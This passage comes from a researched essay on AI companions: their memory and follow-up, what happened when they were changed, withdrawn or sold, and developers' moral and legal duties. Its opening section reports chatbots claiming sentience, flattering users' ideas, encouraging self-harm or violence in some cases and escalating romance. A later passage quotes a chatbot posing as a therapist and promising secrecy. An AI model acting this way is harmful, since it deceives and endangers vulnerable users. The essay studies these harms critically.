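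By this coding, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having great importance. In one log, a user discussed new discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church. Another user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

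After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted, on average, more than twice as long as it did after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

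Moore and colleagues are cautious about causation. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may talk for longer and turn to romance. Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on. Researchers can't use the logs to distinguish between these explanations, because nobody assigned similar users to short and long conversations.

The chatbots responded far worse to people in danger than newer models did in simulated crises. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. They discouraged violence in only 17% of their responses to 82 messages about it. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's main figures, though one passage gives this figure as 17% too.

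Some users in the logs created a form of memory themselves. They used rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next, and tested whether it was still the same one when they returned. One user had the chatbot describe its own personality, then pasted the description into new conversations and kept revising it. Several users feared that the company would erase a conscious being, and the researchers thought this fed their delusions about AI developers. A developer that removes memory to discourage attachment can't assume that its most attached users will start over. The study didn't code whether a product's own memory was on, so it doesn't show how much that contributed.

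These logs also can't show how common such spirals are. The sample came from people who had suffered harm and were willing to report it, or whose families were, and the researchers then removed logs without delusions, so they were certain to find delusions in all 19. The sample also has no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, so nobody can tell whether constant flattery or claims of sentience predict a spiral. The same messages may also be common in the conversations of users who aren't affected by them.

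Estimating the risk would require a random sample of users large enough to capture a rare outcome, and a measure of what happened to them. Only developers have conversations on that scale. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data on confirmed harms and borderline cases with independent researchers.

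## Interviews on what users want remembered, raised and followed up

In the trials, memory by itself did little to make people feel attached to an assistant. But people who feel no closer to an assistant can still have firm views on whether it should bring up particular things they've said. Researchers have interviewed users about this. The groups had 8 to 20 people, many of them keen users, so the interviews show what can please or upset people but not how common each reaction is.

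### Being remembered without being told so

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Their main findings come from eight of them, whom they asked about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unprompted. The eight used companion apps such as Xingye and general assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Some wrote long romances with invented characters, and others wanted everyday company or somewhere to vent.

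Several users took it as a sign of care when a system remembered well. One felt that a character had "really experienced those stories with me". These users were also disappointed when a system ignored what they had deliberately told it, so a companion that avoided risk by never mentioning the past would disappoint them too.

Users generally preferred a companion to carry on from the past without saying that it remembered. One user liked being asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another described a role-play in which the character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before. Joan would likewise ask Ruth how the concert went, and would sound odd if she first explained that she remembered Ruth was in a choir. The exception was a user who enjoyed revisiting old scenes and wanted the companion to mention them openly, in enough detail to show that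 it had the right one.

### When the past is unwelcome

Accurate memories often came up at the wrong moment. Two days after a low mood, one user was happily singing karaoke when their companion asked, "are you okay?" Another wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold things. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death fight to comfort the user over a remembered fear of thunder.

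Users also objected when a companion would not let a subject drop. One user tried to move on from a painful experience, but the companion kept returning to its details. Another had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of a piece of work. Others felt that their companions relied on an outdated picture of them. One companion still mentioned a cold from weeks before, and another treated its user as introverted in every situation. A third assumed that a user who often confided in it wanted a listener, when the user wanted guidance.

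One user preferred that the system not remember a temporary mood at all, and said that if it had to, "one week is enough". This is reasonable, but a one-week limit would make it harder to notice a slow decline. If the woman in the ten-week example had chosen that limit, the system would have deleted its record of her sleepless nights from week two before she mentioned the skipped dinners in week five.

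Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write instructions for a model. Before using a memory, the model checks whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether there is a reason to use it now, and whether it supports the conclusion the model would draw from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

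The researchers tested the instructions, which combined memory rules with general advice on good conversation, on five models in 80 invented situations. Two AI judges compared the resulting replies with ordinary ones. GPT-6 Pro preferred the replies written with the instructions in 36.5% of pairs and the ordinary replies in 21.3%. For the other judge, Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. Much of this advantage may come from the general advice. For DeepSeek, the model that gained most clearly, GPT-6 Pro favored replies written with the full instructions over ordinary replies by 41 percentage points, but over replies written with the general advice alone by only 10 points. No users judged the replies, so the test can't show what users would prefer.

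Two of the situations are close to the woman's. In one, a user wanted to celebrate finishing an exam, and the ordinary reply suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing. Both judges thought that mentioning them had spoiled the mood. In the other, a user wrote of sleeping badly and feeling frustrated about "that thing". The system had a record of two worries that had disturbed the user's sleep before, a late project and a lease renewal. The ordinary reply offered both as possibilities, while the model with the instructions said it couldn't guess. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply, so rules meant to keep a companion from being intrusive can also make it unhelpful.

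### When the user has to do the remembering

Some users want more follow-up than their devices provide. For *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2026) interviewed nine men in 2024 who had bought early AI assistants. Most owned the Rabbit R1, a pocket device, and others used the Humane AI Pin, the calendar service Ohai or the medical service Docus. Because the devices forgot, users had to explain themselves again each time. An emergency nurse said he had spelled out his needs to his Rabbit so often that he had begun doing it with people. Another man dictated his thoughts to a Rabbit on his daily walks. He could look up the transcripts, but the device never used one walk's conversation in the next.

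A Docus user imagined a version of it that would notice he hadn't spoken to his uncle in Cuba for a week and offer to put a call in his calendar. "I'd pay for that," he said, though he didn't mind that Docus didn't recall his medical history. Another man only wanted Ohai to keep his diary organised. People evidently differ in what they want followed up, and the same person may want follow-up about his family but not about his health.

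People in relationships with general assistants often keep the history themselves. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people with AI companions, a survey of 43 and an analysis of 41,867 Reddit posts and comments. Most of the Reddit discussion concerned ChatGPT. None of the 13 had set out to start a romance, and several had begun by using the AI for job applications or other work. Many kept "memory documents" recording milestones and facts about both parties, sometimes in Google Docs, and regularly pruned what was excessive or out of date. One woman saved her companion's description of himself "in case I need to remind him". Some left much of the record-keeping to the companion.

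Users who edit their companion's notes decide much of what it can draw on, which gives them more control than most people have. It also makes a decline harder to notice, because a user who deletes the notes from a better month removes the evidence that she has got worse.

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Several were more worried that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much. Some felt heard because their companion remembered them, and they told it more than they had intended. They protected themselves mostly when deciding what to share, for instance by using false names or withholding photographs, because they doubted they could take anything back later. One assumed that the company would "keep a copy on their side of things" after a deletion.

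### Correcting what the system has concluded

Older adults who helped design a memory companion wanted it to know them and wanted control over what it knew. In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) held design sessions with 11 people aged 63 to 78, then built a voice companion called MeBo and had 20 others, aged 66 to 78, try it. Participants in the design sessions expected a companion to build on earlier conversations, but one who wanted to be the one to start them said, "I wouldn't want the device to engage me".

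MeBo keeps a list of what it has stored and labels each item either "You said this" or "MeBo noticed". Users can correct or delete items by voice or on screen. When stored items suggest a decline, the labels separate what the user reported, such as "I was awake until three", from what the system guessed, such as "seems depressed". Users can hardly correct a guess they don't know the system has made. The 20 participants rated managing the stored memories among MeBo's best features, and one trusted it "significantly more" because they could delete anything. MeBo's use of calming techniques was the lowest-rated feature, though still well liked.

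MeBo also gives unresolved worries priority over other memories, so it might ask about last week's sore knee before it asks about an old holiday. The user starts the conversation and the companion then follows up, which is one way to accommodate the participant who didn't want the device to start conversations. However, the 20 people who tried MeBo each had a single session, in which eight scenes represented a year in the life of an invented user, so much of the history was that character's rather than their own. The study therefore doesn't show how people feel when a companion returns, uninvited, to a worry they had months ago.

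### How a companion decides to write first

Some of the decisions that matter most to users are made in code they never see. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects without running them: four companions, four assistants, one borderline case and three components. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions on general-purpose models. Nine described their companions as romantic partners.

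The companions and assistants were built similarly but tended to keep different records. The assistant GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, and it lets records of temporary states expire. The companion Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user and of how the relationship is going. Another companion, pulse, wakes on a timer while the user is away and saves a note about what it did, even if it chose to rest.

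Assistants generally needed a useful reason to send a message. GAIA follows up on explicit reminders and on tasks it is tracking, but not on things the user only mentioned, so it would not ask the woman about her sleep. Companions could write because of the relationship alone. Miru treats a long silence as a reason for a light greeting, and its instructions suggest that a long absence may mean coldness. That interpretation would not fit a user who has stopped writing because she is depressed. The add-on dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes unless the model explicitly chooses to do nothing.

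The systems also differed in what happened when a user declined an invitation or a suggestion:

| System | Type | What follows a refusal | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | The next invitation to play a game comes later | A waiting period set in the software |
| Leon | Assistant | Similar suggestions become less frequent | A model's judgment that the user meant no |
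| GAIA | Assistant | The assistant should not repeat the offer | The model obeying a written instruction |
| Miru | Companion | The response becomes part of a record of the relationship | How the model later uses that record |

A user can't tell these apart in conversation. Someone who says "not now" to a friend can usually see whether the friend has understood. In Miru's case, Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the user the note about her refusal. These are small open projects. Commercial companions may work differently, but their users can't inspect the code.

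### Whom users credit and whom they blame

The women knew how their companions worked, often because they had set up the mechanisms themselves, but they still experienced some actions as the companions' own. One woman had mentioned to her companion in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, a timer she had configured woke the companion, and it searched the school's website. She was moved, and explained that the waking was programmed but the search was "something he decided at that moment".

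Some users blamed failures on the technology or the company rather than the companion. One woman was hurt when her companion forgot things, but she put this down to engineering and said, "He himself isn't like that." People in Lee and colleagues' study saw unwelcome updates as something the company had done to their companion, and criticised companies for explaining the changes poorly. Replika users told Chiu and Foote that, on privacy, they trusted the companion more than the company behind it.

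So users often credit the companion for its kindness and blame the company for its faults. This is convenient for the developer, which gains the user's affection through the kindness and can apologise for the faults as technical problems. If assistants can't yet owe anything, the developer has to answer for both. Feng and colleagues likewise locate accountability in the settings, meaning what a companion keeps, when it makes contact, and whether anyone can inspect and enforce those choices. Users who build their own companions share some of the responsibility. A company that supplies only the model isn't to blame if a user adds a badly chosen timer, but it would be if it had sold the companion with that timer switched on.

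### What acceptable noticing would involve

These accounts suggest that when the woman asks for her resignation letter, her companion should bring up just one memory that bears on how she is now. It could mention her sleep, which may have something to do with why she is leaving. Listing all four remarks would be accurate, but it would sound as though the companion had been keeping a file on her.

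The assistant should write the letter first, because that is what she came for, and then ask a question that allows for good news. "Are you sleeping any better than when we did that spreadsheet?" continues an earlier conversation, as the question about the jasmine did, whereas "I've noticed signs of depression" gives her a label she may have to argue with. It shouldn't coldly refer her to a helpline instead, since several of the people Lee and colleagues studied found abrupt redirections distressing. It can be tactful without always agreeing with her, and some of the people in that study counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship.

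She should be able to decline easily, and her refusal should last. The software should store and enforce it as a rule, rather than leave a model to remember it or to conclude that she is becoming distant. Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep information, to use it in a particular reply and to mention it. Someone who says "don't bring up my sleep" hasn't clearly agreed to let it silently shape every answer. If the companion isn't sure whether it may raise her insomnia, it can ask whether she would like to talk about anything besides the letter, since asking permission to discuss the insomnia would already raise it.

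If a user wants something forgotten, the developer should delete what the system inferred from it as well as her original words. Feng and colleagues found systems that kept the old version of a corrected fact beside the new one, or hid deleted records for a time before erasing them. Telling a model to ignore a memory doesn't delete it either, because the text is still in the model's context. One memory component, Ombre Brain, lets memories fade into an archive unless they are important, often recalled or emotionally intense. It might therefore retain the memory of a user's worst night while archiving things she would rather the companion remembered.

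These conditions reduce the conflict between noticing and privacy, but they come largely from complaints about companions. No study has followed people whose companion met all the conditions, so it isn't known whether those people would welcome being asked or be any better off.

### Whether expecting something makes it owed

Docus had never offered the kind of reminder the man wanted about his uncle, so it did him no wrong by not providing one. But a company that advertises a companion that "shows up when it counts" and designs it to ask about users' troubles has given them a reason to expect some follow-up.

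Obligations therefore depend on what a product gives people reason to expect, and not just on what they happen to expect. The nurse with the Rabbit had guessed that the device would never do what the advertisements promised, and said he was "not fully disappointed". If obligations depended on each customer's actual hopes, the company would owe him less because he had learned not to believe it. Users also aren't owed what they want when it would harm them. For example, a person losing touch with reality may badly want a companion that agrees with him.

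Users may not have settled expectations. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) found people unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to an AI partner, though one participant thought a romantic AI partner should have been "loyal and committed". Most had no clear picture of the relationship's future. In *Servant by default?* (2023), a survey of 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Alexa, people saw the relationship more as master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. That survey predates most of the products discussed here, and it describes how people saw the relationship, which is not quite the same as what they thought it required.

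In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked about norms more directly. They surveyed 432 American adults about how far they expected care, hierarchy, transaction and mating in seven kinds of relationship, including close friends, a teacher and student, and a mental health provider and patient. They wanted to learn whether people apply the same norms to AI as to humans, the question raised by Earp and colleagues' theory of roles. Such a survey can show what people think software should do when it acts as a friend or therapist. Because it compares roles, it is less useful for learning whether a longer history with the same companion adds to those expectations.

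Even a clear result would need a further argument to establish an obligation. In their earlier proposal for such research, Reinecke and colleagues point out that people once accepted doctors making decisions with little input from patients, who now have much more say. They suggest giving some initial weight to moral judgments that are widely shared, stable and responsive to good reasons, and less to judgments that change with irrelevant details of presentation. That caution is especially important here because the British trial found that a warmer manner made people more likely to see the AI as a friend.

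A better test of whether history matters would keep the AI's role the same and change only its past with the user. Researchers could describe a companion that ignores a user's trouble sleeping, and tell half the participants that the user signed up yesterday and the other half that she has confided in it for ten weeks. Both companions would need the same information about her, so that any harsher judgment of the older companion's silence reflected the shared past. The new companion could already have that information if it had imported a summary from another assistant, as Gemini can.

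## What happened when companions were changed, withdrawn or sold

Most of the experiments and interviews studied ongoing relationships. But companies have changed companions overnight, withdrawn them and sold them to new owners. A user may have been relying on the stored history, the companion's character or being able to reach it, and she can lose any one of these while keeping the others.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 disruptions to AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, the company withdrew a character, a model or the whole service. In others, it capped messages, restricted romantic talk or put a new model behind a familiar character. Safety or legal pressure caused 15 of the disruptions, commercial or organisational trouble caused 11, and product development caused 5 (one had two causes). In 20 of the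 30, the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a copy of the conversations, a refund or temporary access to the old version.

### The Replika update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. Replika strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without announcing it. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied, "let's change the subject". Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that someone else was answering.

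De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from the weeks before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after. They searched for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone". The share of posts containing such phrases rose fivefold, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts).

That figure depends heavily on the four earlier posts. If there had been eight, the increase would have been two and a half times. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, partly because unhappy users had something to post about, so the change in share can't show how many people got worse. The content of the posts is better evidence of what upset users. Of 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness. Sixty of those blamed changes in the companion, and 40 described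 losing it altogether. Negative posts remained unusually common for most of the month. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 101 Replika users to compare their relationships. On average, they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, and found it more supportive and more satisfying, though a close family member scored higher on all three. The researchers recruited them from Reddit, and they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may be unusually solitary. If so, the results reflect their friendships as much as their feelings about Replika. In a second survey, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite brand (64 against 47 on a 100-point scale) but less than a pet (75).

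On 24 March, Replika let people who had joined before February go back to the old version. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. The average mourning score was 51 out of 100 when the imagined companion turned cold, 39 when it turned cold but users could switch back, and 8 when it did not change. The option to switch back therefore helped, but left much of the distress.

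Even improvements could feel like a loss. In another imagined update, mourning rose from 14 to 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and to 40 when it became able to love 600 other users at the same time. Developers apparently can't predict how an update will feel to users from whether it improves the product. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users feel they have lost someone when an update changes several of the traits by which they recognise their companion.

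### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many people used GPT-4o as a companion, though OpenAI never sold it as one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they protested. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

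The company acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though To Vima, a Greek newspaper that republished a Wall Street Journal report, pointed out that this could be hundreds of thousands of people. All of them paid at least $20 a month and had to pick the model from a menu for every new chat. According to the report, officials also said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because the company had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer ones.

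Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he heard that GPT-4o was being withdrawn. He says the model talked him out of suicide one night in April, and he called getting rid of it "evil", according to The Decoder. His account deserves weight, although nobody can know what another model would have done that night. Lawyers for people who say GPT-4o harmed them allege that it put engagement before safety. Most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, but their sample can't show how often such harm occurred. The model's warmth may well have helped some users and endangered others.

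The protests have continued. In October 2026 a supporter of the Keep4o campaign proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He did not want the training data or methods, and compared the request to keeping a dish without asking for the recipe. Users also complained in November when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and some called its replacement inferior, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

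### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets, which included users' conversations. The companions might well survive the sale, but what users had told them in confidence would pass to a company those users had never dealt with.

A Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

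In November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up the day before. The judge allowed the bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

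By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The data included chats, locations and "risk scores", according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026). The attorneys general also argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes their court filing, which says that one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

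Smirks and Pangs won the December auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

The exclusion answers the most serious objection, though a teenager who gave a false age will count as an adult unless the company has found out. It doesn't help adults who believed the same promises. Their interests conflict, because a character that loses its chat history can't remember them, while a buyer that receives the history learns what they told the character in confidence. The company could let each user decide by asking whether to transfer her chats, send her a copy or delete them. Deleting the chats of everyone who didn't answer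 would probably lower the sale price, leaving less money for the company's creditors.

Richardson's theory of partial entrustment supports asking the user, because a company can't simply pass on a user's permission, just as someone who borrows a car can't lend it to a stranger.

### Promises, notice and time to leave

Lange bases what a developer owes in such cases largely on the duty of candour, which applies from the moment the user signs up. If a companion expresses commitments that the developer won't keep, the developer has misrepresented the relationship, even if it didn't mean to deceive. The chatbot therapist's promise of secrecy is a clear example. Lange does not ask a developer to keep a relationship going for ever.

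Lange thinks candour also requires a developer to announce later changes that matter to users, such as a new model, personality or memory system, before making them. The developer should give reasons that help users decide whether to stay, preserve their history, in a form they can take elsewhere if possible, and allow them reasonable time to leave. He bases this on consent, because someone who agreed to talk to one companion hasn't agreed to talk to a different one. If nobody tells her about the change, she doesn't choose to continue in the way she chose to sign up. In his earlier paper, Lange also suggested a period in which users could opt out of an update that alters a companion's personality.

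Replika failed this test almost completely. Its users had no warning and did not know why their companions had changed or for how long. OpenAI did better with GPT-4o by giving a date and a reason. Its fifteen days' notice was enough to save old conversations, but it seems short for people who, by OpenAI's own account, had asked for the model back because they needed more time. According to OpenAI's help page, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Organisations with work to reorganise got seven weeks longer than people who had lost a confidant. This difference might be defensible if the individual users were the ones in danger, but then OpenAI should have told them so.

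The more serious problem with the stated reason is that, if the reported concern about harm was part of the decision, users needed to hear about it. A user who learns that the model has been hard to make safe might reconsider what it has been telling her, but hearing only that OpenAI is retiring an unpopular model gives her no reason to do so.

Other companies have given users practical help. When Inflection turned to business customers, it gave users of its assistant Pi a tool for exporting their conversations. Embodied, which made Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed. It released OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. The companion service Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead and offered no such help. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 Soulmate users, most of whom found the loss painful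 and often described it as a death. Many tried to recreate their companions on other platforms, which is much easier with a copy of the conversations.

The evidence that these measures reduce distress is fairly weak. Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the breaks, from 90 days before each to 14 days after. They used software to estimate how many expressed anxiety, loneliness and similar states, and compared them with unrelated communities to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when a break began. The odds of loneliness rose 49% more when the company gave no practical help than when it gave some, although the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 7% to 108%.

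Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but signs of depression then grew faster where the company had explained little. These estimates are all uncertain because there were only 19 breaks, most of them included partly because users had complained. They are also based on what people posted, not on direct measures of their health. An experiment that Do and colleagues cite gives more direct support for warning users. People felt less loss when the researchers warned them before ending an immersive conversation with an AI, and the warning helped the most attached people most.

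But notice is useful even if it doesn't make people feel better. A user who knows the date can copy out what she wants to keep, tell a friend what is happening or cancel her subscription beforehand.

### Changes made for the user's own good

A developer can be entirely open about a change and still, in Lange's view, have no right to make it. In his example, a developer alters an assistant to resist its users more. The developer expects to lose business, announces the change and explains that users will benefit, but Lange thinks it has still breached the duty of good faith. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideological commitments guide her. He thinks developers have wide freedom to design a product for new users, but much less to impose the new design on people who signed up for the old one.

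He makes exceptions for complying with the law, preventing abuse, and protecting minors and third parties, as long as that is the developer's real reason. A developer acting on its own view of what is good for users should justify the change more fully and let them choose where it can.

Replika had a legal reason to act in Italy and to keep children away from sexual content, but that reason did not obviously apply to adult subscribers elsewhere. It eventually restored the old version for people who had joined before the change, which matches Lange's distinction between existing and new users almost exactly.

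Character.AI's treatment of teenagers fits his exception better. After legal pressure that followed a 14-year-old's suicide, the company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day before the ban. Do and colleagues note that some teenagers found the loss very distressing. Their distress was a reason to help them through the change, but it didn't justify letting them keep an unsafe product.

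The withdrawal of GPT-4o is much harder to judge because the people who wanted to keep the model included many adults who knew what they were choosing. Lange's example of the resisting assistant doesn't settle the matter, since he stipulates that the developer has seen no pattern of harm. If OpenAI had seen such a pattern, its duty of care required a response. It could try to make the model safer before withdrawing it, but its officials reportedly found that difficult.

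OpenAI could also have warned people and let them decide. Adults may take risks with their own lives, and Estrella would surely have accepted this one. But GPT-4o's readiness to agree was part of its appeal, and a user's wish to keep a model is weaker evidence that it is good for her if it has spent months agreeing with her. A warning would also be least effective for the users in most danger, because someone losing touch with reality is less likely to recognise that it applies to her. If the evidence of harm was as serious as the report implies, OpenAI was probably entitled to withdraw the model, even from people it had helped.

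The same evidence was a reason to withdraw the model with particular care. In Do and colleagues' analysis, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more when a break removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or romantic conversation. The plausible range is again wide, from about 10% to 91%. If a company believes some users are dangerously attached to a model, it should expect those users to be at risk when the model is withdrawn. It could stop offering the model to new users, give existing ones a few months, and provide human support around the final date. This would prolong some people's exposure, so how long the transition lasts should depend on how quickly the harm develops.

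OpenAI complicated its safety case by continuing to sell access to GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. That access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). People can build companions with an API too, although a model might be more dangerous in a consumer app than in a business tool.

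Publishing a model's weights would meet the demand for continuity most fully, because anyone with suitable equipment could run a private copy that no company could rewrite. But nobody could recall those copies or correct their faults, so if the model had been withdrawn over safety, the harm would continue for as long as people used it.

### How people leave each other

Suppose Joan, who sees her friend Ruth on Thursdays, takes a job in another city. She doesn't owe it to Ruth to turn the job down, but she should tell her before she moves, and Ruth will expect her to phone. They will no longer meet on Thursdays, but they will keep most of their friendship. A few breaks in AI companionship are like this. When the companion app SpicyChat stopped working on iPhones, for example, its users mostly lost convenience, because they could still find the same characters on its website.

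Suppose instead that Joan stays but changes. She becomes religious, gives up gossip and no longer laughs at the jokes they used to share. Ruth may miss the old Joan badly, but Joan hasn't wronged her, because people are entitled to change. A developer can't claim this entitlement on a companion's behalf when it ends erotic role-play or makes the companion less warm, because the developer chose those changes and the companion didn't.

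A therapist who closes her practice is a better model for developers. She may retire, move or run out of money, and her patients can't make her continue. They can expect her to tell them well in advance, use the remaining sessions to prepare them, help them find someone else, and keep their notes confidential rather than sell them. If she came to think that her treatment was making a patient worse, she should stop it, but she should tell the patient first.

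The comparison with therapy is too generous to companion developers in one respect. Patients usually know that therapy will end, and a good therapist works towards the day when they no longer need her. Companion users have no such expectation, and some companies encourage them to expect the relationship to last. When De Freitas and colleagues were writing, Replika sold a lifetime subscription for $299.99. A buyer has good reason to think the company has promised more than a month's notice.

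A developer's main obligation, then, is to end the relationship well, not to continue it indefinitely. Nobody can run a service for ever, and a duty to preserve every companion would include the ones that harm people. But the more a developer has encouraged people to rely on a companion, the longer it should keep the companion available while they find other support, unless it is doing them serious harm. A company that sold access for life should honour that promise or refund a fair share of the money. A user in crisis needs a person to take over before she loses her companion, just as Joan should not drop Ruth this spring.

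All this costs money, which a failing company doesn't have. Character.AI was deciding what to do with millions of people's private conversations while its creditors were waiting to be paid. A developer should build the export tool and decide who may ever receive the chats while it still has paying customers, and it should tell users what it has decided before they start confiding in the companion.

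## What laws, courts and developers' own rules require

A developer that misses a user's decline, or discontinues a companion product without warning, may behave badly without breaking any law. Anyone who sues it for negligence must show that it had a legal duty of care, and courts recognize a duty to help less readily than moral philosophers do. New York and California have created some specific duties for companion products. Developers have also published their own rules, and users may be entitled to rely on some of them.

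### When the law requires someone to help

Tort law covers compensation for injuries that don't arise from a contract. In most American states, it doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. If a man in a bar sees someone poison a stranger's drink and says nothing, the victim's family will probably get no compensation from him. But anyone whose own conduct creates a danger has to take reasonable care.

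Friendship adds little to a person's legal duties. If Joan watched her friend Ruth lose weight all spring and said nothing, Ruth would have no case against her. The best-known exception is *Farwell v. Keaton* (1976), in which a teenager drove around with a badly beaten friend, then left him in the car overnight, and the friend died. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the teenager had a duty to get help because the two had set out to spend the evening together and he had begun to look after his friend. The court did not rely on the length of their friendship.

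Some relationships create a legal duty to protect. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, then released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, since he had never met the victim. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

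In a 2018 case about a UCLA student stabbed by a classmate, the same court described what makes a relationship "special". One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has some control over the means of providing it. The relationship also has boundaries, so the duty is owed to a limited group rather than the public at large. A long-term user's relationship with an AI companion might meet the first two conditions, and her dependence may well grow over the months. The third is harder to meet, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can argue that they are the public. Her lawyer could reply that people who have confided in the product for months form a much smaller group.

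A California precedent also weighs against the idea that confiding in someone is enough to create a legal duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), pastors had counselled a young man who later killed himself, and they knew he had attempted suicide before. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court found no such duty for counsellors who aren't therapists, and held that knowing about a danger doesn't by itself create a special relationship. Developers can cite this ruling in their defence, but the court was partly worried about discouraging people who counsel for free, and companies that sell companionship by subscription have less claim to that protection.

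A person can also take on a duty by starting to help, which lawyers call a voluntary undertaking. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), after a tug ran aground near a light that had gone out. The Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. A helper is usually liable only if her carelessness increased the danger or if another person came to harm by relying on her. This kind of undertaking is narrower than the one in Lange's fiduciary theory because it covers only the help someone has begun or promised to give.

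### The stalking case

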